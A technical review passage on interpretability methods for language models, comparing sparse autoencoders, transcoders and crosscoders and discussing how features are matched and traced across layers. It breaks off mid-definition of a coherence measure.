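A sparse transcoder is not always a good substitute for an MLP block. A ReLU block behaves like a linear map close to any given input, and this map can pass on changes along many directions, whereas a transcoder with 32 active features can pass on changes along at most 32. In a model with 768 dimensions, small changes along the other 736 or more directions don't affect the transcoder's output unless they switch a feature on or off.

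Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore add a linear path alongside the features:

$$\text{SST}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

They suggest that the skip connection lets the features mainly represent what the block does beyond a linear map. The matrices $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero and $b_{\text{dec}}$ starts at the average MLP output, so before training the skip transcoder outputs that average for every input.

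The linear path also changes the weight between features in distant layers. If a block with a skip transcoder lies between features $i$ and $j$, the output of feature $i$ also passes through $W_{\text{skip}}$, which adds $e_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i$ to the weight. This term doesn't depend on the text either (apart from normalisation), but no feature represents it, so a reader who looks only at features will miss its effect. Paulo and colleagues leave the analysis of $W_{\text{skip}}$ to future work.

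### The cross-layer transcoder

With per-layer transcoders, every MLP block needs its own features, even if several blocks write related content for the same reason. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one feature write to many blocks' outputs. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, the features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^{\ell}$, and the prediction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier ones write there:

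$$z^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'} .$$

The loss covers all layers together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|d_i^{\ell}\|\, z_i^{\ell}\right).$$

Here $\|d_i^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder directions, and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is close to a count of active features and hardly shrinks large activations.

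A CLT feature has one encoder direction but a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. The weight from feature $i$ at layer $s$ to feature $j$ at a later layer $t$ is therefore a sum over everything that feature $i$ has written before $j$ reads the residual stream:

$$w_{i \to j} = \sum_{\ell = s}^{t-1} d_i^{\,s \to \ell} \cdot e_j .$$

In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) reproduced the model's most likely next token more often than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. CLTs also produce simpler graphs, though this can be because they skip intermediate steps that the model performs.

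CLTs take a lot of compute and memory because the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. A 16-layer model needs 136 of them, compared with 16 for per-layer transcoders. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B. Its decoder matrices hold about 18 billion parameters, many times more than the model itself. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors with 300 million tokens of text, and storing the model's activations for those tokens would have taken about 20 terabytes without compression. *CLT-Forge* reports explained variance of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 at low L0, so the features still miss a fair amount of the MLP blocks' output.

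### Crosscoders

Crosscoders come from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they present as preliminary work. Their basic crosscoder computes one activation per feature from a whole set of layers and reconstructs all of those layers from it:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{l} = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}^{l} .$$

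The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l} \|x^{l} - \hat{x}^{l}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{l} \|d_i^{\,l}\| ,$$

where $d_i^{\,l}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ at layer $l$. Its length, the decoder norm, shows how strongly the feature appears at that layer, and a norm near zero means that it is practically absent.

The penalty sums the decoder norms over the layers, so a feature with norm 1 in six layers is penalized as much as six separate SAE features with the same activation. This makes the loss comparable to the summed losses of separate SAEs. If the penalty instead used the norm of all the decoder directions joined into one long vector, the same feature would be penalized only $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ times as much as a feature in one layer, which favors features that spread across layers. Anyone who measures dependence from decoder norms should therefore check which penalty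 the crosscoder used.

Lindsey and colleagues use an imaginary model to illustrate why crosscoders are useful. Two features are present by some layer, the MLP blocks two and three layers later combine them into a third, and all three then persist. Separate SAEs need 13 features to describe this, most of them copies, while an ideal crosscoder needs only three.

The basic crosscoder is acausal, which means a feature's activation can depend on later layers as well as earlier ones. Such a feature is useful for describing what several layers share, but it can't be a step in the model's computation, because its activation may depend on information the model hasn't yet computed at the layers where the feature first appears. A weakly causal crosscoder avoids this because each feature reads from only one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. In a strictly causal crosscoder, such as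 the CLT, features predict only what the model computes after the point where they read.

To test whether layers can share features, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. It also needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model at a given reconstruction error, which suggests that much of what separate SAEs learn is redundant. But each crosscoder feature takes about 18 times as much computation to train, and at large compute budgets the crosscoder needed roughly twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. A weakly causal version needed a dictionary 3 to 4 times as large to match the acausal one.

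They also trained a crosscoder on the two sides of one MLP block. It computes its features only from the residual stream before the block and uses them to reconstruct both that stream and the block's output. Most features fell into three groups: those found only before the block, those found on both sides, and those found only in the output. The block presumably computes the features in the last group. One of these activated on words for uniqueness such as "special" and "exceptional", and each of the earlier features that fed into it activated on one of these words in specific contexts. An ordinary transcoder can't separate these groups because it never has to reconstruct its input.

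| Dictionary | Reads | Predicts | Question about layers it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | activity at one place | the same activity | Is a feature present here, and does a similar one exist at another layer? |
| Per-layer transcoder | input of one MLP block | output of that block | Which earlier features contribute to this one, and by what fixed weight? |
| Skip transcoder | input of one MLP block | output of that block, partly by a linear map | The same, with the linear part of the block kept separate |
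| Cross-layer transcoder | residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones | Which later MLP outputs does one feature help to predict? |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | one layer | that layer and all later ones | How long does a feature last after it appears? |
| Acausal crosscoder | several layers | the same layers | In which layers does one feature appear, and how strongly? |

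### "SAE transcoder"

The phrase "SAE transcoder" conflates two kinds of dictionary. A per-layer transcoder and an SAE can have exactly the same architecture and differ only in the training target. The "auto" in "autoencoder" refers to reconstructing the input, so a transcoder isn't a kind of SAE. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders as one family whose members differ in their inputs and target outputs.

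Some papers use "transcoder" differently. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses it for a dictionary on image models that still reconstructs its own input, and calls it a variant of the SAE. The "sparse feature transcoder" in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) predicts the next layer's whole hidden state instead of the output of one MLP block, so its features also have to account for attention and for information that the layer leaves unchanged.

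An SAE's inputs and outputs are in the same space, and training often starts with the encoder as a copy of the decoder. *Gemma Scope* does not initialize its transcoders this way because their inputs and outputs are in different spaces. A transcoder feature could detect the word "Paris" and produce an output that promotes "France". Two transcoder features can therefore have similar encoder directions but very different decoder directions, so anyone searching for matching features in another layer has to specify which directions they are comparing.

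### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found transcoders at least as good at a given sparsity. They also examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which one each feature came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to mean much. Of the features with a clear pattern, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

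Paulo and colleagues used more models and automated the judging. They trained TopK dictionaries on the MLP blocks of four models. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from 40 examples, then used the descriptions to judge new examples. In one test, called fuzzing, it is given a text with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the feature activates on them. Guessing would score about 50%. They also measured how much inserting each dictionary into the model increased next-token loss.

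| Model | Active features | Fuzzing score: SAE / transcoder / skip (%) | Rise in loss: SAE / transcoder / skip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

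Skip transcoders did better than SAEs on both measures in every row. Plain transcoders had much better descriptions than SAEs on Pythia-160M, but they raised the loss more. So plain transcoders beat SAEs only on interpretability, which is the advantage the paper's title claims.

Even the gap in interpretability may not come entirely from the training target. A feature's description is based on the texts that activate it, and the encoder determines which texts those are. The transcoders' encoders read the input of the MLP block, while the SAEs in this comparison read its output. Dunefsky and colleagues trained the SAE for their blind test on MLP inputs for this reason, and found hardly any difference in interpretability between it and the transcoder. The input of an MLP block may be easier to describe than its output.

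In the *Gemma Scope* release, by contrast, the single set of transcoders, on Gemma 2 2B, raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did at the same L0. Shi and colleagues say the transcoders were strictly worse across the six layers shown, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had reported that transcoders' advantage grew with model size.

Two studies from 2026 favour transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared them with SAEs in FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model. It trained three transcoders and three SAEs, differing only in their objective, at three depths and separately for the image and text parts of the model. At matched L0, transcoders reconstructed the MLP output as well as or modestly better than SAEs in all six settings.

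Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, test whether transcoders and SAEs find the right directions. They built a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block are active at a time, and treated the vectors these neurons write as the correct directions. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE, each with 8,192 features and 8 active, on a middle layer, and matched each neuron's vector to the most similar decoder direction in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had lower reconstruction error (0.01 versus 0.038, on a normalised scale).

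The result is surprising because the SAE could in principle have represented these outputs perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can lower its error with directions that are geometrically convenient but that the model doesn't use, while a transcoder must also learn which inputs lead to which outputs. A transcoder with 8 active features may have an advantage because it has exactly the same form as the block it imitates, but transcoders also outperformed SAEs when the forms differed, for example with 4 active features (0.661 versus 0.378) or with BatchTopK (0.701 versus 0.411).

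### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when the measures are separated. A transcoder has a harder task than an SAE because it has to compute the MLP's output, which an SAE receives as its input. A higher loss at the same L0 is therefore unsurprising, and the transcoder's features could still be closer to what the model uses. This can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because Dunefsky and colleagues and *Gemma Scope* both measured loss.

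*Gemma Scope* offers four possible reasons why its results conflict with those of Dunefsky and colleagues. Transcoders may perform less well on larger or more modern models, JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders, other training details may favour SAEs, or one of the two implementations may contain errors. Its example of a modern design is Gemma 2's gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron multiplies two different linear projections of the input. A transcoder feature has only one projection and a threshold, so it could plausibly have difficulty approximating a product.

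Results from Paulo and colleagues suggest that gating is not the main cause. Their plain transcoders did worse than SAEs on Pythia-160M, which has no gated blocks. On Gemma 2 2B, which has gated blocks and is the model *Gemma Scope* used, their skip transcoders raised the loss only a third as much as SAEs did.

Differences in training methods look like a better explanation. Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU with an L1 penalty and no special measures against dead features, and Shi and colleagues note that Dunefsky's team acknowledges tuning the recipe on its own method. *Gemma Scope* used JumpReLU and Paulo and colleagues used TopK, and in both cases plain transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs. Newer training methods may thus have helped SAEs more, perhaps because a plain transcoder still lacks a way to imitate the linear part of the block. But there are few comparisons, and at least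 one looks odd. The plain transcoder on Pythia-160M did worse with 64 active features than with 32, although more features should make the prediction easier, so one of the training runs may have gone wrong.

The experiment on Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model can't settle the question about loss, because the model's MLP blocks are sparse by design. A transcoder there has no dense computation to approximate, and approximating dense computation is probably the hard part in Gemma 2. The experiment does support using transcoders to find the directions a block writes. In ordinary models, these directions may often be close to single neurons, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features resemble a single neuron.

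The choice also depends on what should count as coherence across layers. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier findings that SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar features, while SAEs on neighbouring MLP blocks learn different ones. They regard the repetition as wasted computation and recommend training transcoders instead. But researchers who want to follow a feature from one layer to the next by similarity need to measure that repetition.

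## Coherence as similarity between features in different layers

Similarity measures compare features in different layers by their decoder directions or by their activations on text. Researchers also use different rules to pair the features, so they can get different match rates from the same two dictionaries.

### Directions and activations

Cosine similarity between decoder directions requires only the trained weights. For feature $i$ in layer A and feature $j$ in layer B, whose decoder directions both have length 1, it is the dot product

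$$s_{ij} = d_i^{A} \cdot d_j^{B}.$$

A value near 1 means the two features add nearly the same vector to their layers' reconstructions. It doesn't show whether they ever activate on the same token.

Activation correlation compares what the features do on text. If $f_i(t)$ and $g_j(t)$ are their activations on token $t$, and $\bar f_i$ and $\bar g_j$ are the averages over all tokens, then

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (f_i(t) - \bar f_i)(g_j(t) - \bar g_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_i(t) - \bar f_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (g_j(t) - \bar g_j)^2}}.$$

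Estimating these correlations takes a lot of text, because each feature is inactive on nearly all tokens. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, computed them for all pairs of features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features per layer, on 10 million tokens. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of the pairs were active together on ten tokens or fewer. Using ten times as much text changed the correlations by only 0.0002 on average. This small change is weaker evidence that the estimates are reliable than it seems, since many of the correlations are close to zero anyway and chance overlaps distort those of rare features most.

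### From similarities to a match rate

A rule and a threshold turn these similarities into a match rate. Suppose layers A and B each have three features in a plane, and a pair needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to count. The similarities are:

| | b1 = (0.8, 0.6) | b2 = (0, 1) | b3 = (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 = (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| a2 = (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| a3 = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

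The nearest-neighbour rule pairs each feature in layer A with its most similar feature in layer B. Here it pairs a1 with b1, a2 with b2 and a3 with b1. All three pairs pass the threshold, so the match rate is 3 of 3, even though a1 and a3 both match b1. Matching from layer B to layer A gives a rate of only 2 of 3, because b3 has no similarity above zero with any feature in layer A.

The mutual nearest-neighbour rule keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour of b1 is a3, so a1 has no match. The remaining pairs are a2–b2 and a3–b1, so the match rate is 2 of 3.

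One-to-one assignment gives every feature in layer A a different partner in layer B and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. Here it pairs a1 with b1, a3 with b2 and a2 with b3, for a total of 1.6. The first two pairs pass the threshold, so the match rate is again 2 of 3, but the mutual rule found neither of them. The assignment separates a2 from b2, although they are identical, because keeping them together would force a1 or a3 to pair with b3, which points away from both, and the total would be lower. Setting all similarities below the threshold to zero beforehand prevents a bad leftover pair from lowering the total, and the assignment then finds the same two matches as the mutual rule.

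The appropriate matching rule depends on what might have happened between the layers. If two features merge into one, nearest-neighbour matching can match both to the merged feature, while a one-to-one rule has to leave one out or give it a poor partner. A one-to-one rule is suited to testing whether two dictionaries contain the same features in a different order. Under either rule, the match rate needs context to be meaningful. In a large dictionary, a feature is more likely to have a fairly similar neighbour by chance. Dictionaries trained separately on the same layer also contain partly different features, so even identical layers would not reach a 100% match rate.

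### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, apply one-to-one assignment to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the pairing $\pi$ that minimises the summed squared distance between paired weights. For decoder directions, that is

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \big\| d_i^{A} - d_{\pi(i)}^{B} \big\|^2 .$$

If all directions have length 1, each squared distance equals $2 - 2 s_{i\pi(i)}$, so the solution is the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, as in the example.

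They then change the lengths on purpose. The vectors in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer, and so do the JumpReLU thresholds of the SAEs trained on them, but the unit-length decoder directions contain no trace of this growth. Balagansky and colleagues therefore fold each feature's threshold $\theta$ into its weights. With $e$ for the encoder direction and $b$ for the feature's bias, the new values are

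$$e' = e/\theta, \qquad b' = b/\theta, \qquad d' = \theta\, d, \qquad \theta' = 1 .$$

Folding doesn't change the SAE's output. For example, a feature with a threshold of 4 and a pre-activation of 6 contributes $6d$ before folding. After folding, its activation is 1.5 and its decoder direction is $4d$, so it still contributes $6d$. The length of a folded decoder direction is the size of the smallest contribution the feature can make while it is on.

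Folding changes which pairs win. Every feature appears exactly once in any pairing, so the sum of the squared lengths is fixed, and for the decoder directions the assignment now maximises

$$\sum_i \theta_i^{A}\, \theta_{\pi(i)}^{B}\, s_{i\pi(i)} .$$

Features with high thresholds therefore influence the matching more, and the best match for a feature that makes small contributions can be assigned instead to a feature that makes large ones.

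To check the pairs, Balagansky and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the two features in each pair as the same, possibly the same or different, based on their published descriptions. Folding improved the ratings, and paired features also activated together more often. Matching on decoder directions alone worked about as well as matching on all the weights, but matching on encoder directions alone worked badly. One-to-one assignment must match every feature, so some pairs make little sense. For example, it paired a feature for research institutions at layer 19 with a feature for installation processes at layer 20.

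In the early layers, hardly any pairs had the same description, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame differences in L0 between the dictionaries. When they chose dictionaries with more similar L0, the matched features predicted the next layer's activity better. But L0 can't be the whole explanation, because the matches remain poor for several layers after it settles. In their original dictionaries, L0 jumps between 59 and 141 in layers 0 to 4, then stays between 68 and 83 up to layer 24. They also suggest that early features mix several meanings, which makes short descriptions unreliable. The paired features in the early layers did sometimes activate together, which supports this.

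The descriptions of features matched from layers 10, 12 and 20 gradually became less similar as the distance between layers grew, but they stayed noticeably related for about five layers.

SAE Match also allows a test that needs no descriptions. Balagansky and colleagues encoded the residual stream at one layer, moved each activation to the matched feature at the next layer, and decoded the result with the next layer's dictionary. This skips a layer of the model. From layer 10 onwards it raised the next-token loss only a little. But at those layers, a simpler method did about as well without any matching, by passing on the earlier layer's own reconstruction as if it were the next layer's activity. So the test shows that the matched directions are close enough to add little loss, but most of its success comes from how little one layer changes the residual stream.

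### Features passed on, combined or specialised

Balcells and colleagues tried matching features by decoder cosine similarity but dropped it because the first results were not promising. They instead matched features by the correlation between their activations. A feature counts as passed on if its correlation with some feature at the next layer is at least 0.95, and as disappearing if there is no such feature. It counts as new if no feature at the previous layer correlates with it that strongly. By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer of GPT-2 small, and the share reaches 80% in the later layers.

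Those percentages depend heavily on the threshold. An experimenter chose the threshold by looking at pairs of features with similar correlations, judging from GPT-3.5's descriptions whether the features in each pair meant the same thing, and raising or lowering it accordingly. Some of the descriptions were wrong. For example, GPT-3.5 described one layer-0 feature as being about a geographical location, but the feature activates on the letters "ria" and has a correlation of 0.992 with a layer-1 feature that GPT-3.5 described correctly. The threshold is therefore a rough guide at best. The description ratings for SAE Match have the same problem, though they used descriptions from a newer model.

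Some features clearly persist across layers. A feature for panic has a counterpart at each of the first several layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 from one layer to the next. For more complex cases, Balcells and colleagues use two directional measures. They count a feature as active on a token if its activation is at least 20% of its maximum. *Necessity* is the share of the later feature's active tokens on which the earlier feature is also active. *Sufficiency* is the share of the earlier feature's active tokens on which the later feature is also active.

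Some combinations of features resemble logic gates under these measures. A layer-2 feature for Estonia has a necessity of at least 0.999 with two layer-1 features, one for places in the Baltic region and one mainly for place names connected with Estonia. The Estonia feature is practically never on unless both earlier ones are, as in an AND gate. A layer-1 feature for "Life" resembles an OR gate, because either of two layer-0 features for names containing "Life" is almost always enough to switch it on. Neither result fully establishes a gate, because high necessity doesn't show that the Estonia feature comes on whenever both earlier ones do, and high sufficiency doesn't rule out other ways of switching on the "Life" feature.

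Other features become narrower. A feature at layer 2 that responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data is connected to a feature at layer 4 that responds mostly to evidence in court.

Balcells and colleagues also checked whether features only seem to disappear because the next SAE leaves them in its error vector. They projected that vector onto the directions of features that had disappeared. If the content were still there, the projection should grow with the feature's activation. They found no sign of such growth, which suggests that content left in the error vector is not the main reason for disappearances in GPT-2 small. But the test covers only the old direction, so it would miss content that has moved to a new one.

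### When direction and meaning come apart

Suppose a feature for French text has the decoder direction (1, 0) at layer A, and the next layer, B, cancels this vector and writes the same content along (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away. The layer-B feature activates on the same tokens, so the correlation is 1, but the cosine similarity is only 0.5. A match rate based on directions, with a threshold of 0.7, would count the feature as having disappeared.

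If the direction instead turns by 30 degrees per layer, neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity of 0.87 and are easy to match. After three layers the directions are perpendicular, so a direct comparison of the first and last layers would miss the feature, while a chain of matches between neighbouring layers would still follow it. Balagansky and colleagues found that chains did worse than direct matching over longer distances in Gemma 2. If steady rotation were the main reason that matches weaken with distance, the chains should have done better, though errors also add up along a chain. Shone and Dunlap found that neuron outputs keep roughly the same meaning at most layers, which also suggests that large rotations are uncommon.

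In the opposite case, a direction stays the same while its meaning changes. Suppose a feature at layer A activates on every use of the word "bank", 100 times in 10,000 tokens. At layer B, a feature with the same decoder direction activates only on the 20 uses that refer to a river bank, because attention has by then brought in the context. The cosine similarity is 1, but if both features have an activation of 1 whenever they are on, the correlation is only about 0.45. Necessity is 1 and sufficiency is 0.2, which identifies the change as a specialisation. If layer B reused the direction for something unrelated, the cosine similarity would still be 1, but the correlation would be about zero.

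Correlation handles both cases better than cosine similarity, but it can fail to distinguish old content that the model has moved from a new fact that it has retrieved. Suppose a feature at layer A activates on the name "Einstein", and the next MLP block retrieves his birthplace, Ulm, and writes it along a perpendicular direction. A feature for this new vector would activate on nearly the same tokens, so its correlation with the Einstein feature would be close to 1, while their cosine similarity would be 0. The rotated French feature gives similar values, even though the model only moved old content in that case.

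| | High correlation | Low correlation |
|---|---|---|
| High cosine similarity | content passed on unchanged | direction reused, or meaning narrowed |
| Low cosine similarity | content moved to a new direction, or new content computed from it | no direct relation, or one of several inputs to a combination |

Checking whether the old direction is still present can help distinguish the two cases. In the Einstein case, layer B probably still has a feature for the name as well as one for the birthplace, while the old direction is gone in the French case.

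### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoid matching features between layers by training a single SAE on residual-stream vectors from all layers of a model. Each layer's vector is a separate example, and each feature has the same encoder and decoder directions at every layer. Unlike a crosscoder, a multi-layer SAE computes a separate activation for each layer, which shows the layers where a feature is active.

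Lawson and colleagues expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, because neighbouring layers have similar residual-stream vectors. To test this, they turn a feature's activations on one token into a distribution over layers:

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} f_j(x_{t,\ell'})},$$

where $x_{t,\ell}$ is the vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is on at only one layer. Combining the distributions for all tokens on which the feature is active gives its spread over the whole corpus. For example, a feature that is on only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another has a variance of 0 for each token but 9 for the two together.

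Over 10 million tokens, the average spread of a single feature across layers was 54% to 88% of the spread of all features combined, so most features are active at many layers. But a feature's spread on a single token was about 1% to 10% of its spread over the corpus. On any given token, a feature is mostly active at one layer or a few close together, and those layers vary from token to token.

Features in two layers can have the same decoder direction even if the model doesn't carry that content from one layer to the other on any actual text. The model may reach the same kind of content in different layers for different tokens.

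Part of the result could come from the method. Separate dictionaries can each fit a direction that drifts from layer to layer, but a shared dictionary has only one encoder direction per feature, so a feature may stop activating as its direction drifts. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a set of learned maps that bring each layer's vectors closer to the last layer's coordinates. With these maps, the spread on a single token was larger relative to the feature's spread over the corpus, as expected if drift had hidden some persistence. However, the corpus-wide ratio fell to between 37% and 41%, and the overall pattern stayed the same. The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, so it may not undo drift in content that doesn't affect those predictions.

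TopK may also contribute. These SAEs keep 32 features per vector, so a feature whose pre-activation barely changes can still switch off because the pre-activations of other features have risen above it. The analysis would be worth repeating with fixed thresholds.

### Tracing where a feature came from

Similarity can also distinguish the features a layer receives from those it adds. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compare a residual-stream feature at the end of a layer in Gemma 2 2B with the features in three other dictionaries, for the residual stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. They find the highest decoder cosine similarity in each. This is the nearest-neighbour rule, so several features can share a predecessor.

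If a feature has a close match only in the earlier residual stream, it was probably passed on. If it has close matches both there and in one of the two blocks, this suggests that the layer processed an existing feature. If it has a close match only in a block, it may be new at this layer. Some features have no close match anywhere, and cosine similarity can't explain them.

To compare these readings with feature activity on text, Laptev and colleagues sampled tokens from web pages, children's stories, mathematical texts and Python code. For each active feature, they recorded which of its three nearest neighbours were also active. Features whose only active neighbour was in the MLP output tended to have high cosine similarity with that neighbour and low similarity with the earlier residual stream, as expected. Decoder directions are thus a usable stand-in for shared activity in this model,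 although Balcells and colleagues dropped them for GPT-2 small after poor early results.

The two studies also report different effects of depth. Balcells and colleagues find the most turnover in the later layers, whereas Laptev and colleagues find that after layer 18 fewer features come from the MLP block alone and more come from the residual stream. The studies use different models and count features differently. Balcells and colleagues count each feature in the dictionary once and require a correlation of 0.95. Laptev and colleagues count a feature each time it is active, which gives common features more weight, and they require only that a predecessor be active on the same token. A few very common features that persist could therefore produce Laptev and colleagues' result even if most of the dictionary changes.

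Laptev and colleagues also removed a feature's predecessor from the model's activations and checked whether the feature switched off. Removing the nearest neighbour was far more effective than removing one chosen at random from the five nearest. This is weaker evidence of a causal link than it seems, because most SAE features have encoder directions that resemble their decoder directions. Subtracting a vector similar to the feature's own direction therefore tends to lower its activation regardless of what the model computes.

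Droste, Adriano and colleagues published a stricter comparison in September 2026, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They looked for triples in which an earlier residual-stream feature and an MLP-output feature together predict a feature at the end of the layer. They then removed the MLP feature's contribution on tokens where both were active, and called the effect strong if the final feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations. They found 262,735 triples between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, and 38,125 of them had strong effects.

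Strong effects occurred in 70.2% of the triples whose MLP feature and final feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all triples. But in 88.0% of the triples with strong effects, neither the earlier feature nor the MLP feature had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the final feature. Even a threshold of 0.4 would have missed 62.1% of them. In Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked triples between layers 21 and 22, a threshold of 0.7 would have missed 53.6% of the triples with strong effects, and a threshold of 0.4 would have missed 18.9%.

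These percentages probably overstate how often cosine similarity fails. Droste and colleagues rank triples by how much better the two features predict the third together than separately, which favours combinations over copies. One strong link from an MLP feature can also count several times if it appears with different earlier features. Because a sparse feature is off on most tokens, two standard deviations may be only a modest change compared with its activation when it is on. Still, the results fit what Balcells and colleagues found with Estonia. A feature that the model builds from two others needn't point in the same direction as either, so a match rate based on cosine similarity detects copying much better than combination.

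### Single-cell models

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, found far less similarity between layers in Geneformer, a transformer that takes gene activity in single cells as input. Kendiukhov trained TopK SAEs on all 18 layers, and only 2% to 3% of features had a match at the next layer by decoder similarity. Of the 4,608 features at layer 0, 114 had a match at layer 1, 10 at layer 8 and almost none beyond layer 10.

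Yet almost all features were linked across layers by their activations. Kendiukhov compared layers 0 and 5, 5 and 11, and 11 and 17, and counted two features as linked if they were active together more than eight times as often as expected if they were independent. Between 97.4% and 99.8% of features had at least one such link. This threshold is easy to meet, because each feature has thousands of possible partners and needs only one, and rare features can meet it with a few shared positions. It is also much looser than a correlation of 0.95. Still, the two results show how far directions and activations can diverge in one model.

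It's unclear how much of this gap reflects the model itself. The SAEs explained 77% to 85% of the variance, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain it, but differences between training runs could. Matching features between two dictionaries trained on the same Geneformer layer would show the highest match rate to expect. The comparison with language models is also rough, because Balcells and colleagues matched features by correlation and SAE Match pairs every feature.

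The few Geneformer features that persisted across layers were less likely to correspond to known biology. Among layer-0 features with matches in at most three layers, 59.6% corresponded to a known biological category, such as a pathway or a set of interacting proteins, compared with 3.7% of those with matches in four to ten layers. Kendiukhov concludes that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer instead of carrying it along fixed directions. If so, selecting features for persistence would leave out most of the biologically informative ones.

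## Coherence as dependence of one feature on several layers

A single crosscoder feature covers several layers, so researchers don't have to match separate features across layers. They still need to know how much each layer contributes to it, which they can check quickly with decoder norms. Lindsey and colleagues plotted the norms of 50 random features from their 18-layer crosscoder and found that most features were strongest at one layer. In some, the norm fell abruptly on either side of the peak, but often it fell gradually, and many features had substantial norms at most or all layers. The decoder directions were much more similar across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted considerably, even between layers where the norm stayed high.

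A feature can have a large decoder norm at a layer without needing information from that layer to activate. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures this dependence separately from the norms.

### Norm coherence and functional coherence

Norm coherence is the sum of a feature's decoder norms divided by the largest one. For feature $i$ in a crosscoder that covers $L$ layers, with decoder direction $d_i^{\,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, it is

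$$c_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \|d_i^{\,\ell}\|}{\max_{\ell} \|d_i^{\,\ell}\|}.$$

The score is 1 if the feature writes to only one layer and $L$ if all its norms are equal.

Functional coherence is the same ratio, but it replaces each norm with the relative change in the feature's activation when the layer's input is missing:

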